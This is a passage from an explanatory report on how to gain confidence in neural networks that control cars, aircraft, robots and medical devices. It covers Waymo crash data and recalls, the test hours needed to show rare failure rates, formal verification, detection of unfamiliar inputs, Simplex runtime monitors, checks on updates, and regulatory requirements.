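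On this evidence, Waymo's cars crash less often than human drivers in the areas where Waymo operates. A car that contains neural networks can therefore drive more safely than the average person, at least with the mapping, testing and restrictions that Waymo adds. Teoh and colleagues caution that crashing less often than human drivers, who include drunk and distracted people, doesn't by itself make a system safe. Their result doesn't extend to other companies, which don't publish the mileage needed for the comparison.

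Crash rates can also fail to reveal a dangerous software change. Waymo's figures combine miles from many software releases, and the school bus fault would not have appeared in any of those figures because it caused no collisions. It is a separate problem of ordinary testing to determine how many miles a company needs to demonstrate a very low rate of fatal crashes.

### Expansion to new cities

A driving system that enters a new city faces the same kind of test as the pedestrian detector sent from Germany to Los Angeles. Waymo's published injury crashes per million miles don't show a collapse in the newer cities:

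| City | Miles driven (millions) | Waymo | Human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 0.56 | 1.95 |
| San Francisco | 82.4 | 0.67 | 6.71 |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.86 | 2.49 |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.52 | 3.25 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.81 | 6.44 |

Early results from a new city can be very uncertain. In the IIHS study, Waymo's crash rate in Austin was 3 percent higher than human drivers', but this was based on only two crashes, so the true rate could have been anywhere from about an eighth of the human rate to almost four times that rate.

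These figures measure how well Waymo's cars drive after the company has prepared for a city, not how well an unchanged network transfers to it. Waymo also decides when the service is ready to open. In April 2025, it planned to begin collecting data in Tokyo with human drivers, according to a Reuters report cited in *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026).

This preparation includes mapping. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) note that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has already mapped. A map can show where lanes, traffic lights and crosswalks are, so the networks don't have to infer everything from the cameras. It doesn't help them recognize a pedestrian in unfamiliar clothing, and it can become outdated when a road changes. Retraining on local recordings can teach the networks to recognize such sights, but developers then have to check that the new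 version still works in the earlier cities.

Waymo has also reduced its operating domain, the set of conditions in which its cars are meant to work, after discovering a weakness. On 20 April 2026, on a road with a 40 mph limit, an empty car detected water that might be too deep to cross. It slowed down but drove on, so the failure lay at least partly in how the software responded to the detection. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which covers 3,791 vehicles, Waymo used weather controls and map changes that same day to keep its cars away from fast roads with a raised risk of flooding while it worked on a permanent remedy.

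Two months later, Waymo recalled 3,871 vehicles because they could enter closed freeway construction zones and continue at speed. NHTSA's *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026) states that the company restricted freeway driving until it could update the software. Restrictions like these work quickly and leave the networks' weights unchanged, so they can't cause forgetting. But they protect only against conditions that the company can recognise in advance.

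They also limit what the crash figures can show. Waymo's human benchmarks exclude freeways, and none of the five cities gets much snow. Education Week lists Baltimore, Philadelphia and St. Louis among the cities where Waymo plans to test its cars. All three get snow in winter, but the 271.3 million miles provide almost no evidence of how the cars would drive in it.

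## Why ordinary testing is not enough for high-safety control

Some control functions must fail so rarely that no affordable amount of testing could confirm that they do. The argument for demanding more than test results from a neural network in such a function has four premises:

1. A high-safety function must fail extremely rarely across its whole operating domain.
2. Test results support claims only about conditions like those tested.
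3. Retraining a network to cover new conditions can remove behaviour that earlier tests confirmed.
4. Nobody can yet find either problem reliably by reading the code or the weights.

If all four premises are true, a network can pass every test its developers run and still not warrant the confidence its function requires. Engineers established the first two for conventional software long before deep learning.

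### How much testing a rare failure requires

Suppose a system fails p times per hour on average, at random moments. The chance that it runs for n hours without failing is about e^(−pn), which drops to 5 percent when p × n reaches 3. This gives a simple rule:

failure-free hours needed for 95 percent confidence ≈ 3 / p

The 95 percent is not the probability that the system is safe. As *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) explains, it means that if the true failure rate were higher than p, there would be at most a 5 percent chance of seeing no failures. The rule leads to very long tests:

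| Highest acceptable failure rate | Failure-free hours | Time with one unit | Time with 1,000 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 hours | 3,000 | 4 months | 3 hours |
| 1 in 100,000 hours | 300,000 | 34 years | 12.5 days |
| 1 in 10 million hours | 30 million | 3,420 years | 3.4 years |
| 1 in a billion hours (10⁻⁹ per hour) | 3 billion | 342,000 years | 342 years |

The last of these rates applies to catastrophic failures in civil airliners. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) calls it probably the most frequently quoted requirement. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10 percent chance of at least one such failure in 30 years.

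Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), examined two shortcuts. The first is to fix each bug as it appears and extrapolate the improvement. In one program, the failure probability per input fell below 0.001 after six fixes. On that trend, engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach a failure probability of one in a billion for a ten-hour flight, and the last bug would take about 340,000 years to appear.

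The second shortcut is to test faster than real time, which works only for systems that rarely have to act. If each test takes a tenth of a second, a system that receives one input a month needs about 16 days of testing. At the same speed, a flight controller that receives ten inputs a second needs more than a million years.

Littlewood and Strigini also calculated what an observer with no earlier opinion of a system should expect after t₀ hours without a failure:

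chance of t more hours without a failure = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

A system that has run for 1,000 hours without failure has a 50 percent chance of running another 1,000 hours without failure and a 10 percent chance of running another 9,000. Justifying much more confidence than this requires good reasons from outside the test.

In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini wrote that faster computers had made much longer simulated tests practical. Confidence then depends more on whether the simulator is accurate and the program that checks the results is correct. They also rejected a single numerical limit for all software. In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (2014), Ashmore likewise argues that engineers can measure software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all.

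### Miles needed to measure road deaths

Human drivers in the United States had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety* (2016), calculated how far autonomous cars would have to drive without a death to show, with 95 percent confidence, that their rate is no higher:

miles = ln(1 − 0.95) / ln(1 − 0.0000000109) ≈ 275 million

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover the required 275 million miles or so. A single death during the test would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. Waymo's 271.3 million driverless miles come close to the first requirement, but they cover many software releases, so no single release has driven that far.

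It takes far more driving to show that self-driving cars are safer than human drivers than to show that they are no worse. Kalra and Paddock found that if the cars' true death rate were 20 percent lower than that of human drivers, they would have to drive 11 billion miles to have an 80 percent chance of demonstrating the difference. That would take the same fleet about 500 years. Injuries are much more common than deaths, so 3.9 million miles without a reported injury would be enough to show that the cars' injury rate is no higher than that of human drivers.

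### When the environment or the weights change

Engineers can load a bridge more heavily than traffic ever will and conclude that lighter loads are safe. Littlewood and Strigini point out that software usually lacks this continuity. A detector that finds pedestrians in thick fog may miss one in light fog at dusk, so developers need evidence for each condition.

For example, suppose a car with a frozen network drives 30,000 hours without a failure, 300 of them in fog. By the rule above, its failure rate is below 1 in 10,000 hours overall, but the upper limit for fog is 1 in 100 hours. If the car then moves to a city that has fog a fifth of the time, it could fail once every 500 hours and still be consistent with the test record. That is 20 times the original limit, even though the car hasn't changed.

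The developers might then retrain the network on foggy images. The retrained network hasn't driven any of the 30,000 hours, and the old record applies to it only if retraining left the relevant abilities intact. Littlewood and Strigini describe a similar problem with bug fixes in conventional software. A bad fix can do unlimited harm, and they see no way to gain high confidence in a fix except to run the program for a long time without the fix causing a failure.

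Developers can rerun old test scenarios after each update, but 1,000 passes without a failure only show, with 95 percent confidence, that the network fails in less than about 0.3 percent of scenarios. This limit requires a random sample of scenarios, and it no longer applies if developers keep adjusting the network until it passes the same 1,000.

Replaying recorded drives is a quick way to test a new network, but if the network brakes earlier than the old one did, the recording no longer shows what would happen next. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, note that a safe outcome after braking doesn't prove that braking was necessary. Assessors have to simulate what would have happened without braking, and their answer depends on the simulation.

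### Reading the code or the weights

In a conventional program, an engineer can find the lines of code that make a car wait for a school bus and check whether an update changed them. A neural network has no such lines, and retraining may slightly change millions of weights.

The studies of network internals help only partly. A linear probe needs labelled examples, so it can't reveal a problem in a situation that nobody has thought of, and the risk estimate by Han and colleagues doesn't predict how much a model will forget. Formal proofs can rule out some errors, but they require an exact description of correct behaviour, and nobody has one for recognising a pedestrian.

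### Objections to the premises

Freezing a network prevents it from forgetting during operation, and its test results stay valid as long as its surroundings don't change. That may be years for a robot in a closed factory cell. Public roads keep changing, so developers of driving systems eventually have to choose between an outdated network and a retrained one with a shorter track record.

Pretraining has reduced both forgetting and poor transfer, which weakens the second and third premises for products that can tolerate occasional errors. In the simulated robot tasks of Hu and colleagues, a pretrained model's success rate on earlier tasks fell by only 0.3 percentage points. But that is 3 extra failures in every 1,000 attempts, and experiments of this size can't detect one extra failure in a million.

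Developers also don't have to discard all earlier evidence after a change. With conservative Bayesian inference, an assessor states only a few defensible beliefs, such as being 80 percent confident that the failure rate is below some level. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) describes how the assessor then uses the most cautious result from all the probability distributions that fit those beliefs.

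*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) applies this method to an unchanged car that moves from winter to summer driving. The assessor is 80 percent confident, for each season, that the car fails in at most 1 in 10,000 scenarios, and 90 percent confident that summer is no worse than winter. After 200 summer scenarios without a failure, the assessor is 84.4 percent confident that the car fails in at most 1 in 1,000 summer scenarios. Adding 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios raises that confidence to 89.9 percent.

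The 1,000 winter scenarios provide about as much evidence as 120 summer ones, and further winter scenarios add less and less. The result also depends on the belief that the new conditions are no worse. *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020) uses similar reasoning for a new version of software that engineers believe is better. But a retrained network may have forgotten some of what it learned, so developers need separate evidence that it is at least as good as the old one.

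Salako and Muhammad show that if a log records errors without separating missed hazards from false alarms, even an assessor who tries to be cautious may reach a dangerously optimistic conclusion. They also describe a proposal by Bishop and colleagues to deploy cars in stages, which limits early risk while evidence from safe driving accumulates.

A robotaxi that only has to match human drivers faces a much easier standard than an airliner's flight controls. At 25 miles per hour, the death rate for human drivers is about one in 3.7 million hours, roughly 270 times the limit quoted for airliners. Littlewood and Strigini similarly argue that a moderately dependable surgical robot could reduce risk because surgeons make many errors. Waymo's crash record supports this argument for driving. But a single bad update can affect a whole fleet, as Waymo's August 2025 release did, whereas human drivers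 don't all develop the same fault at once.

Conventional software also fails, and the statistics above apply equally to it. But engineers can run its functions on separate hardware, so that a change to one is less likely to affect the others. A network whose functions share weights lacks this protection.

Neural networks can be suitable for some control tasks, because many uses don't require a network to be nearly perfect. In these uses, a person makes the final decision or the machine can stop safely. But a network is unsuitable for a function that must almost never fail if ordinary test results are the only evidence of its reliability and nothing limits the harm from its errors. The evidence or safeguards that developers must add depend on the network's role.

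### Advisory tools

An advisory tool, such as a network that marks suspicious X-rays for a radiologist, gives information to a person who makes the decision. Suppose the network misses 5 percent of pneumonia cases and the radiologist misses 10 percent of the cases the network missed. Together they miss 0.5 percent of all cases. If the radiologist comes to trust the tool and looks less carefully at unmarked images, she might miss half of the cases the network missed, which raises the combined figure to 2.5 percent.

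Hospitals therefore have to test the tool and its users together, but an ordinary trial can measure error rates of this size. Users also need enough time and attention to disagree with a tool, which the distracted safety driver in Tempe lacked.

### Controllers with a verified backup

A network can control a robot arm while a simple circuit cuts the power if the arm leaves its permitted area. Suppose the network gives a dangerous command at most once in 1,000 hours, and the circuit fails on at most 1 in 10,000 of these commands. Accidents then happen at most once in 10 million hours.

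To demonstrate this rate directly, engineers would need 30 million hours without an accident. Testing the two parts separately would take 3,000 hours without a dangerous command from the network and 30,000 successful trials of the circuit. Each result has 95 percent confidence, so confidence in both is at least 90 percent. The trials can be quick because the circuit acts only on demand. Retraining the network leaves the circuit unchanged, but engineers must check whether the new network makes errors that the trials didn't cover.

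The calculation is valid only if the backup performs as well during network failures as it did in its trials. Littlewood and Strigini cite experiments in which separately written programs failed together more often than they would have if their failures were independent, partly because some inputs are difficult for every version. A second network that uses the same camera would be a poor backup in fog. The backup also needs a safe state to switch to. A robot arm can stop, but a car on a freeway may first have to reach the shoulder.

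### Sole controllers with no safe stop

If a network alone keeps an airliner in the air, nothing can correct its errors in time, and the aircraft can't stop in mid-air. The network's failure rate must then meet the full safety requirement. If the limit is 10⁻⁹ failures per hour, developers would need 3 billion failure-free hours for each new set of weights, and inspecting the weights can't yet replace that evidence. Networks are currently unsuitable for sole control of an airliner.

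Ordinary testing can be enough when the safety limit is less strict. If a small drone flying over empty fields is allowed one crash per 10,000 hours, 30,000 hours without a crash are enough, provided that the weights and conditions stay the same.

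## Tests of technical safeguards

When ordinary testing isn't enough, engineers can prove some properties of a network mathematically, detect inputs unlike its training data, let a simpler controller take over in dangerous situations, and compare each new version with the old one.

### Formal verification

Formal verification proves that no input in a stated region can produce a forbidden output. Unlike a test, which covers one input, the proof also covers inputs in the region that nobody has thought to test.

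For example, suppose a tiny network slows a car when the car strays from the middle of its lane. The input x is the car's position in metres relative to the middle, from −1 (left) to 1 (right). Neuron A outputs x if x is positive and 0 otherwise. Neuron B outputs −x if x is negative and 0 otherwise. The network adds the two outputs and slows the car by that many metres per second. Engineers want to prove that the network's output never exceeds 1.5.

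Interval arithmetic passes the whole range of inputs through the network at once. Each neuron's output lies between 0 and 1, so the method bounds the sum between 0 and 2. This bound is too loose to prove the rule because it includes the impossible case where both neurons output 1. The verifier therefore splits the range at 0. If x is between 0 and 1, neuron B outputs 0 and the sum is at most 1. The sum has the same limit in the other half, so the rule holds.

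Splitting neurons into on and off cases takes far more computation in larger networks, because 300 neurons have 2³⁰⁰ combinations. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) presented a program that avoids most of these splits. The program searches for an input that breaks the rule. At first, it allows its trial values to violate some of the neurons' formulas. It then corrects the values step by step and narrows each neuron's range, splitting a neuron only after correcting it several times. After splits on about a tenth of the neurons, the narrower ranges often determined whether each of the others was on or off.

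"Reluplex: An Efficient SMT Solver for Verifying Deep Neural Networks" reports tests of Reluplex on an early prototype of ACAS Xu, a system that tells unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. The system's advice originally came from a table of more than 2 gigabytes. The prototype replaced the table with 45 small networks that together take up less than 3 megabytes. Each network receives five numbers, such as the other aircraft's distance and speed, and scores five options: no turn, or a weak or strong turn to either side.

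Katz and colleagues proved that 42 networks always advise a turn in certain situations where the other aircraft is directly ahead. They found that 35 networks broke another rule, but the researchers later judged this behaviour acceptable, so a broken rule isn't always a fault. They also found an input on which one network disagreed with the original table, and they expected retraining to fix this fault.

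Verification has since become much faster. Reluplex took an average of 2.7 hours per network to prove one of the rules, and ran out of time on four networks. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that three tools settled all 186 ACAS Xu queries within the limit of 116 seconds each. The table gives the results of the tool that settled the most queries in each group:

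| Network | Weights | Proved | Violated | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Control of a simulated quadrotor | 275 | 68 | 12 | 0 |
| Large photograph classifier | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Indoor object classifiers | 0.5–7.4 million | 93 | 6 | 1 |
| Traffic sign classifiers | 0.9–1.7 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |

The number of weights is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify, because a proof can cover a very small region. The rules for the indoor classifiers concern camera movements of, for example, a hundredth of a millimetre, far smaller than the camera changes that made robot models fail in LIBERO-Plus. Proofs can cover a larger shift if it can be described mathematically. One set of queries used a second network to slant handwritten digits, and six tools settled all 72 cases.

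Verifiers can also be wrong. Eight of the 13 tools in the main track gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as incorrect or that lacked a required counterexample. The overall winner gave one such answer, and Vibecheck, which came second, gave none, although its creators had written it in two months with an AI coding assistant. The organisers accept a claimed proof unless another tool finds a counterexample, so some errors may go unnoticed. On 200 queries about small vision transformers, one tool claimed to have proved every rule, while the overall winner proved 123, and it is unclear from the scores whether the additional proofs are valid.

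Many proofs assume exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers, so a proof about a network's formula may not hold for the program that runs it. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) gives the example of SoftSign, a function that never decreases in exact arithmetic but sometimes does in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic.

A proof about single outputs doesn't show that aircraft will avoid each other, because that depends on a series of decisions and on how the aircraft moves. In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) studied the whole system by working backwards from every possible collision. They calculated which positions one second earlier could have led there, kept those where the networks would have given the necessary command, and repeated this until they reached the distance at which the system first becomes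 active. Even assuming perfect sensors, immediate turns and another aircraft that flies straight, they found that the networks allowed collisions. Under stricter assumptions about the aircraft's speed, they proved that a version with rounded inputs was safe.

*Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024) also analyzes neural networks together with the motion of aircraft, in this case networks that advise whether to climb or descend. Its method took 47 to 300 seconds to either prove a system safe or list all counterexamples.

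Verification can rule out poor transfer within the range of inputs a proof covers. It can also detect forgetting within that range, but only if engineers repeat the proofs after each update, because a proof applies to one set of weights. Repeating them for the ACAS Xu networks would take at most six hours. For a pedestrian detector, engineers could prove only that small changes to a known image don't make the detector miss a person.

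### Detection of unfamiliar inputs

A program can easily check whether an aircraft's speed lies within the range that a proof covers. Camera images have no such simple limits, so engineers score how unfamiliar each image is. The simplest score uses the network's confidence. If a classifier usually gives its top answer a probability of 99 percent but gives only 55 percent for a new image, the image may be unfamiliar. Other scores measure how far the network's internal activity is from its activity on training images. If the score passes a threshold, the system raises an alarm.

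These scores work best when the new images are very different from the training data. In OpenOOD v1.5, a benchmark that Zhang, Yang and colleagues published in 2023, one of the better methods for ImageNet classifiers had an AUC of roughly 0.95 on clearly different images, such as textures, but just under 0.8 on new categories that resembled the old ones. At 0.8, if one familiar image and one from a new category were picked at random, the familiar one would be rated as more unfamiliar about one time in five. How the network is trained also affects how well the scores work, as Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger report in *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026), so developers have to test the alarm again whenever they retrain the network.

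Even an accurate alarm is usually wrong if unfamiliar inputs are rare. Suppose that 1 input in 1,000 is unfamiliar, and that the alarm detects 95 percent of these but also goes off for 5 percent of familiar inputs. Among 100,000 inputs:

- 100 are unfamiliar, and 95 of them cause an alarm.
- 99,900 are familiar, and 4,995 of them cause an alarm.

Only 95 of the 5,090 alarms, or about 1.9 percent, are correct. A car that processes ten images a second would have a false alarm every two seconds on average. For half the alarms to be correct, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 5 percent to about 0.1 percent while the detection rate stayed the same.

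Fang and colleagues proved in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022) that no algorithm can learn to detect unfamiliar inputs nearly as well as possible in every case. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024) is a longer version of this work.

The difficulty is clearest when familiar and unfamiliar inputs overlap. Suppose that 1 percent of a detector's training images show fog. If the unfamiliar images it later receives are never foggy, the best alarm ignores fog. If nearly all of them are foggy, the best alarm reacts to it. The algorithm produces the same alarm either way because the training images are the same, so that alarm can't be the best in both cases. Fang and colleagues also found conditions under which detection is learnable. Engineers can therefore justify an alarm for a limited set of unfamiliar inputs, but not for everything a car might encounter.

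An unfamiliarity alarm addresses poor transfer, but it can miss forgetting. If the pedestrian detector has forgotten German streets but the alarm compares images with all the earlier training data, German images still count as familiar. The alarm also doesn't measure whether the network's answer is correct, and a network can be right about an unfamiliar image or wrong about a familiar one.

### Runtime assurance

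Runtime assurance limits what a network can do, whatever the cause of its errors. In the best-known design, Simplex, the network controls the machine in normal use, while a runtime monitor checks for danger and can switch control to a simpler, verified controller. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), engineers first used Simplex to test new controllers on safety-critical systems and to update controllers on running systems.

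The monitor must switch while the simple controller can still reach a safe state. For a robot that drives towards an obstacle, it should switch if:

distance to obstacle < distance travelled before the next check + braking distance from the speed reached by then

Suppose a warehouse robot moves at 2 metres per second, its monitor checks ten times a second, and the simple controller can brake at 2 metres per second squared. In the worst case, the network accelerates at 1 metre per second squared until the next check. The robot then travels 0.205 metres and reaches 2.1 metres per second, so it needs another 2.1² / (2 × 2) = 1.10 metres to stop. The monitor therefore has to switch to the simple controller when the obstacle is less than 1.31 metres away.

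This calculation assumes a dry floor. On a wet floor that halves the braking force, the robot needs 2 metres to stop from its normal speed. If the monitor still switches at 1.31 metres, the distance calculated for a dry floor, the robot hits the obstacle at about 1.2 metres per second.

The monitor can also return control to the network. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) allows this only when the system is safe and stable again, since a monitor that returned control too early might switch back and forth. The paper's design combines a controller trained by reinforcement learning with a conventional path-following controller, and was tested in simulations and preliminary field trials. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* demonstrates the design on a pendulum and a small rover.

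The strongest evidence from aircraft comes from a safeguard for human pilots, not neural networks. Since 2014, the US Air Force has equipped F-16 fighters with an automatic system that predicts the aircraft's path over the terrain. If the aircraft is about to hit the ground, the system takes control and pulls up at the last moment. The Air Force credits it with saving at least ten pilots, several of whom had lost consciousness. The system works without identifying why the pilot failed to react, and a monitor for a neural network has the same advantage. But an aircraft has an unusually simple recovery manoeuvre and reliable maps of what it might hit, and a car in traffic has neither.

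Other work extends the design to systems that learn or cooperate. *Assured AI-Native Network Control Loops* (2026) describes Neural Simplex, which pairs a neural network with a verified controller. It also describes a version for several machines, each with its own monitor. Safety is harder to guarantee with several machines because their decisions affect each other. *GURU* (2026) proposes a hierarchy in which learned agents suggest actions, validated programs provide the fallback, and a set of rules determines which is used.

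Simplex protects against both forgetting and poor transfer, as long as the monitor and the simple controller don't rely on the network. But if the monitor gets the distance to a pedestrian from the same detector that failed to recognise her, her presence won't trigger a switch to the simple controller.

### Checks on updates

Before release, developers can run the old and new networks on the same set of test cases, called a regression suite. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) defines a negative flip as a case that the old network got right and the new one gets wrong. The negative flip rate is the share of all test cases that flip this way. Harmon and colleagues measured forgetting in language models the same way, then corrected for guessing.

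Suppose an old pedestrian detector makes 500 errors on 10,000 images and its replacement makes 400, including 150 on images that the old one got right. Accuracy rises from 95 to 96 percent, but the negative flip rate, the share of all images that only the new detector gets wrong, is 1.5 percent. *Measuring and Reducing Model Update Regression in Structured Prediction for NLP* (2022) also divides the flip rate by the new error rate. Here the result is 37.5 percent, the share of the new detector's errors that developers could have avoided by keeping the old one.

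Not all of these flips are due to forgetting, although a person whom the new detector misses is in the same danger whatever the cause. D'Amour and colleagues found that changing only the random seed also changes some answers. Developers can estimate how many flips the seed causes by retraining the old version with a different seed.

*Positive-Congruent Training* reduces flips by distilling from the old network, with extra weight on the images the old network classified correctly. But a regression suite can miss changes in a network's robustness to small disturbances. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) describes updates after which a network still classifies an image correctly but has become vulnerable to slight alterations of it. Tests in the original scenes alone would also have missed most of the losses that Ruiz and colleagues found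 in their robot model. A regression suite therefore needs altered versions of old cases as well as the originals.

Developers can next run the new network in the car without giving it control, a practice often called shadow mode. The new network receives live camera images, and a computer records its commands while the old network drives. People should review the cases where the two networks' commands differ. But the new network's mistakes never affect the car's position, so developers can't see in shadow mode how one mistake would lead to another.

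A staged release then gives the new version control of a few machines at first. Suppose a fleet has 3,000 cars that each drive 15 hours a day, and an update adds a fault that occurs once in 10,000 hours. If 30 cars receive the update, they drive 6,300 hours in two weeks, and there is a 53 percent chance that the fault never occurs in that time. With 300 cars, that chance drops to 0.2 percent. If all 3,000 receive it, the fault occurs four or five times a day. A stage therefore has to last long enough for rare faults to appear, and someone has to notice them. The first known case in Waymo's school bus recall came only after most of the fleet had the new software.

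If a fault appears after an update, developers can restore the old weights. This reverses forgetting completely if they have kept the old version and the rest of the software still works with it, but it also brings back the errors that the update corrected. In some industries, a regulator can approve a plan for such changes in advance.

### How the safeguards depend on each other

*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) proposes using test results and proofs to design the runtime monitor. Tests provide known failures and alarm thresholds, while proofs provide limits that the monitor can enforce. Each safeguard relies on an assumption that others have to support:

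| Safeguard | Failure it addresses | Assumption | Support from the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal verification | Both, inside the stated region | Inputs stay in the region and weights don't change | Input checks in use, new proofs after updates |
| Unfamiliar-input detection | Poor transfer | The machine can respond safely to every alarm | A verified controller |
| Runtime assurance | Both, if a safe state is reachable | The monitor's measurements and physics are right | Proofs and tests of the monitor |
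| Update checks | Mainly forgetting | Test cases resemble real use | Recorded alarms, which supply new cases |

For the warehouse robot, engineers would repeat the proofs and the regression suite for each new network, and set the unfamiliarity threshold again. In use, the simple controller would stop the robot whenever the alarm went off, and the recorded images would go into the next suite. At the alarm rates in the earlier example, however, the robot would stop every two seconds, so the engineers would have to raise the threshold. The alarm would then miss more unfamiliar inputs, and the monitor would have to prevent accidents in those cases without warning.

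All four safeguards can fail together if they depend on the same camera. Suppose a person in a bulky costume steps in front of a car and the detector doesn't recognise them as a pedestrian. The proofs covered only small changes to ordinary images, and the regression suite contained no such costume. Most of the image shows a normal street, so the unfamiliarity score stays low. If the monitor takes its information from the detector, it calculates that the road is clear. A separate radar or laser sensor could still make the car brake, because it measures the distance to any solid object without having to recognise it as a person.

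## What regulators and standards require

The documents that govern learned components differ in legal force. Binding law, such as an aviation regulation, determines whether a product may enter service. Standards describe good engineering practice, and companies follow them by choice or because a regulator or customer expects it. Guidance describes the evidence a regulator is likely to accept. Most documents written for neural networks are standards or guidance, and several are still drafts.

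Regulators and standards bodies have to decide whether a network may learn during operation, how its developers must justify its operating domain and training data, and what happens when developers retrain it.

### Aviation

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published Issue 02 of its concept paper on machine learning in March 2024. This guidance applies only to models frozen at the time of approval. It doesn't cover learning in operation or models trained by reinforcement learning.

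EASA also limits how critical a network's job may be. Aircraft engineers give each component an assurance level from A to E, where a failure could be catastrophic at level A and hazardous at level B. For now, EASA will accept networks trained on labelled data only at level C or below, because it doesn't yet have accepted ways to meet some of its objectives at the higher levels. Engineers can normally lower a component's level if an independent component protects against its failure, but EASA doesn't allow this for machine-learning components. A verified backup controller therefore wouldn't be enough to qualify a network for a function at level A.

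Developers must define the operating domain for the whole system, then describe the conditions in more detail for the network. The permitted range of one condition can depend on another. For example, a camera system that guides landings might be approved for night and for heavy rain, but not for heavy rain at night. Such combinations matter because one shift in conditions can worsen the effect of another, as in the satellite images in *WILDS*. The detailed description also determines which training data the developers need and which inputs the system must detect in operation.

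EASA proposed formal rules in November 2025 (NPA 2025-07). It says they respond to the EU's AI Act and should maintain the current level of safety. The agency told the trade publisher Halldale, for *Navigating the Runway*, that certified systems may not learn during operation. Developers must instead retrain offline and introduce the new model through a controlled and documented process. They must also use training, validation and test data that represent the conditions of use, and monitor the system for falling performance.

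The proposal isn't yet law. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reports that EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply the framework to each area of aviation. In June 2026, EASA (2026) released a proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper for comment. It adds reinforcement learning and systems that act with little or no human involvement.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) separates "learned" AI, which stays fixed in operation, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing. Under the FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, which is a plan rather than a regulation, every new version of a learned system must go through safety assurance again. Its developers must consider the full range of conditions the system will meet during its lifetime. If conditions later move outside that range, the aircraft's ordinary safety monitoring programme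 must handle the change.

Nobody can approve every version of a system that changes as it learns in flight, so the FAA would have to assess the learning process itself. The agency treats this as a research topic and suggests that these systems may need new regulations, such as a requirement for repeated certification.

The FAA expects its existing regulations to be adequate for learned systems, because they require a system to perform its intended function safely, whatever technology it uses. The supporting engineering standards are a bigger problem, because they require engineers to trace each requirement from the aircraft down to the code, which isn't possible with a network's weights.

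EUROCAE, a European body for aviation standards, and the engineering organisation SAE International are writing a new standard meant to fill this gap, under the names ED-324 and ARP6983. SAE and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a set of slides from August, gave June 2026 as the target for publication. EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the working group's page, still lists the standard as a draft, with a target of 31 December 2026. A report on reinforcement learning is due six months after that.

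### Road vehicles

ISO 26262, the main safety standard for electronics in cars, covers hazards caused by malfunctions, such as a broken sensor or a software bug. It grades each hazard from A to D by how severe the harm could be, how often the situation arises and how easily people could avoid the harm. D is the strictest grade, unlike in aviation, where A is the strictest.

ISO 21448 is the car standard most relevant to poor transfer. It requires developers to look for situations in which a system without faults is still dangerous, including situations they haven't yet thought of. For example, a pedestrian detector that misses a person in a bulky costume may be running exactly as its developers built it.

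ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, adapts both standards to AI. It covers data selection, testing, the safety argument and measures after release. A PAS, or publicly available specification, is an early form of standard that ISO can later revise or withdraw.

UN vehicle regulations are binding in the countries that apply them. Regulation 157 covers systems that keep a car in its lane without the driver's constant attention. The manufacturer must state the conditions in which the system works, and the system must detect when the car is about to leave those conditions and alert the driver to take over. The regulation has no detailed rules for training data.

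Regulation 156, on software updates, covers retraining because new weights count as new software. Before an update, the manufacturer must check whether it affects any approved system and, if so, involve the approval authority. A car that changed its own weights on the road would bypass this check, so the regulation leaves little room for learning in operation.

The UN's vehicle forum had scheduled a June 2026 vote on a broader regulation for automated driving. The draft requires monitoring after release and a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the system is safe.

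The United States doesn't apply these UN regulations. Manufacturers there certify their own vehicles, and the federal regulator usually acts only after a defect appears. Waymo could therefore install its August 2025 release across the fleet without prior federal approval, and the recall came months later.

### Medical devices

US law gives developers of medical AI a way to change a device without a new review each time. In 2022, Congress allowed the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve a predetermined change control plan together with the device. The FDA's guidance of December 2024 describes three parts:

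- a list of the planned changes
- a protocol for collecting data, retraining, testing and releasing each change
- an assessment of the benefits and risks.

A 2019 FDA discussion paper illustrates this with software that monitors intensive-care patients and raises an alarm when they become unstable. Under an approved plan, the manufacturer could retrain the software to give fewer false alarms, provided that it still detected at least as many real emergencies. The manufacturer would need a new review before claiming that the software could predict an emergency 15 minutes in advance, because the plan didn't include that claim.

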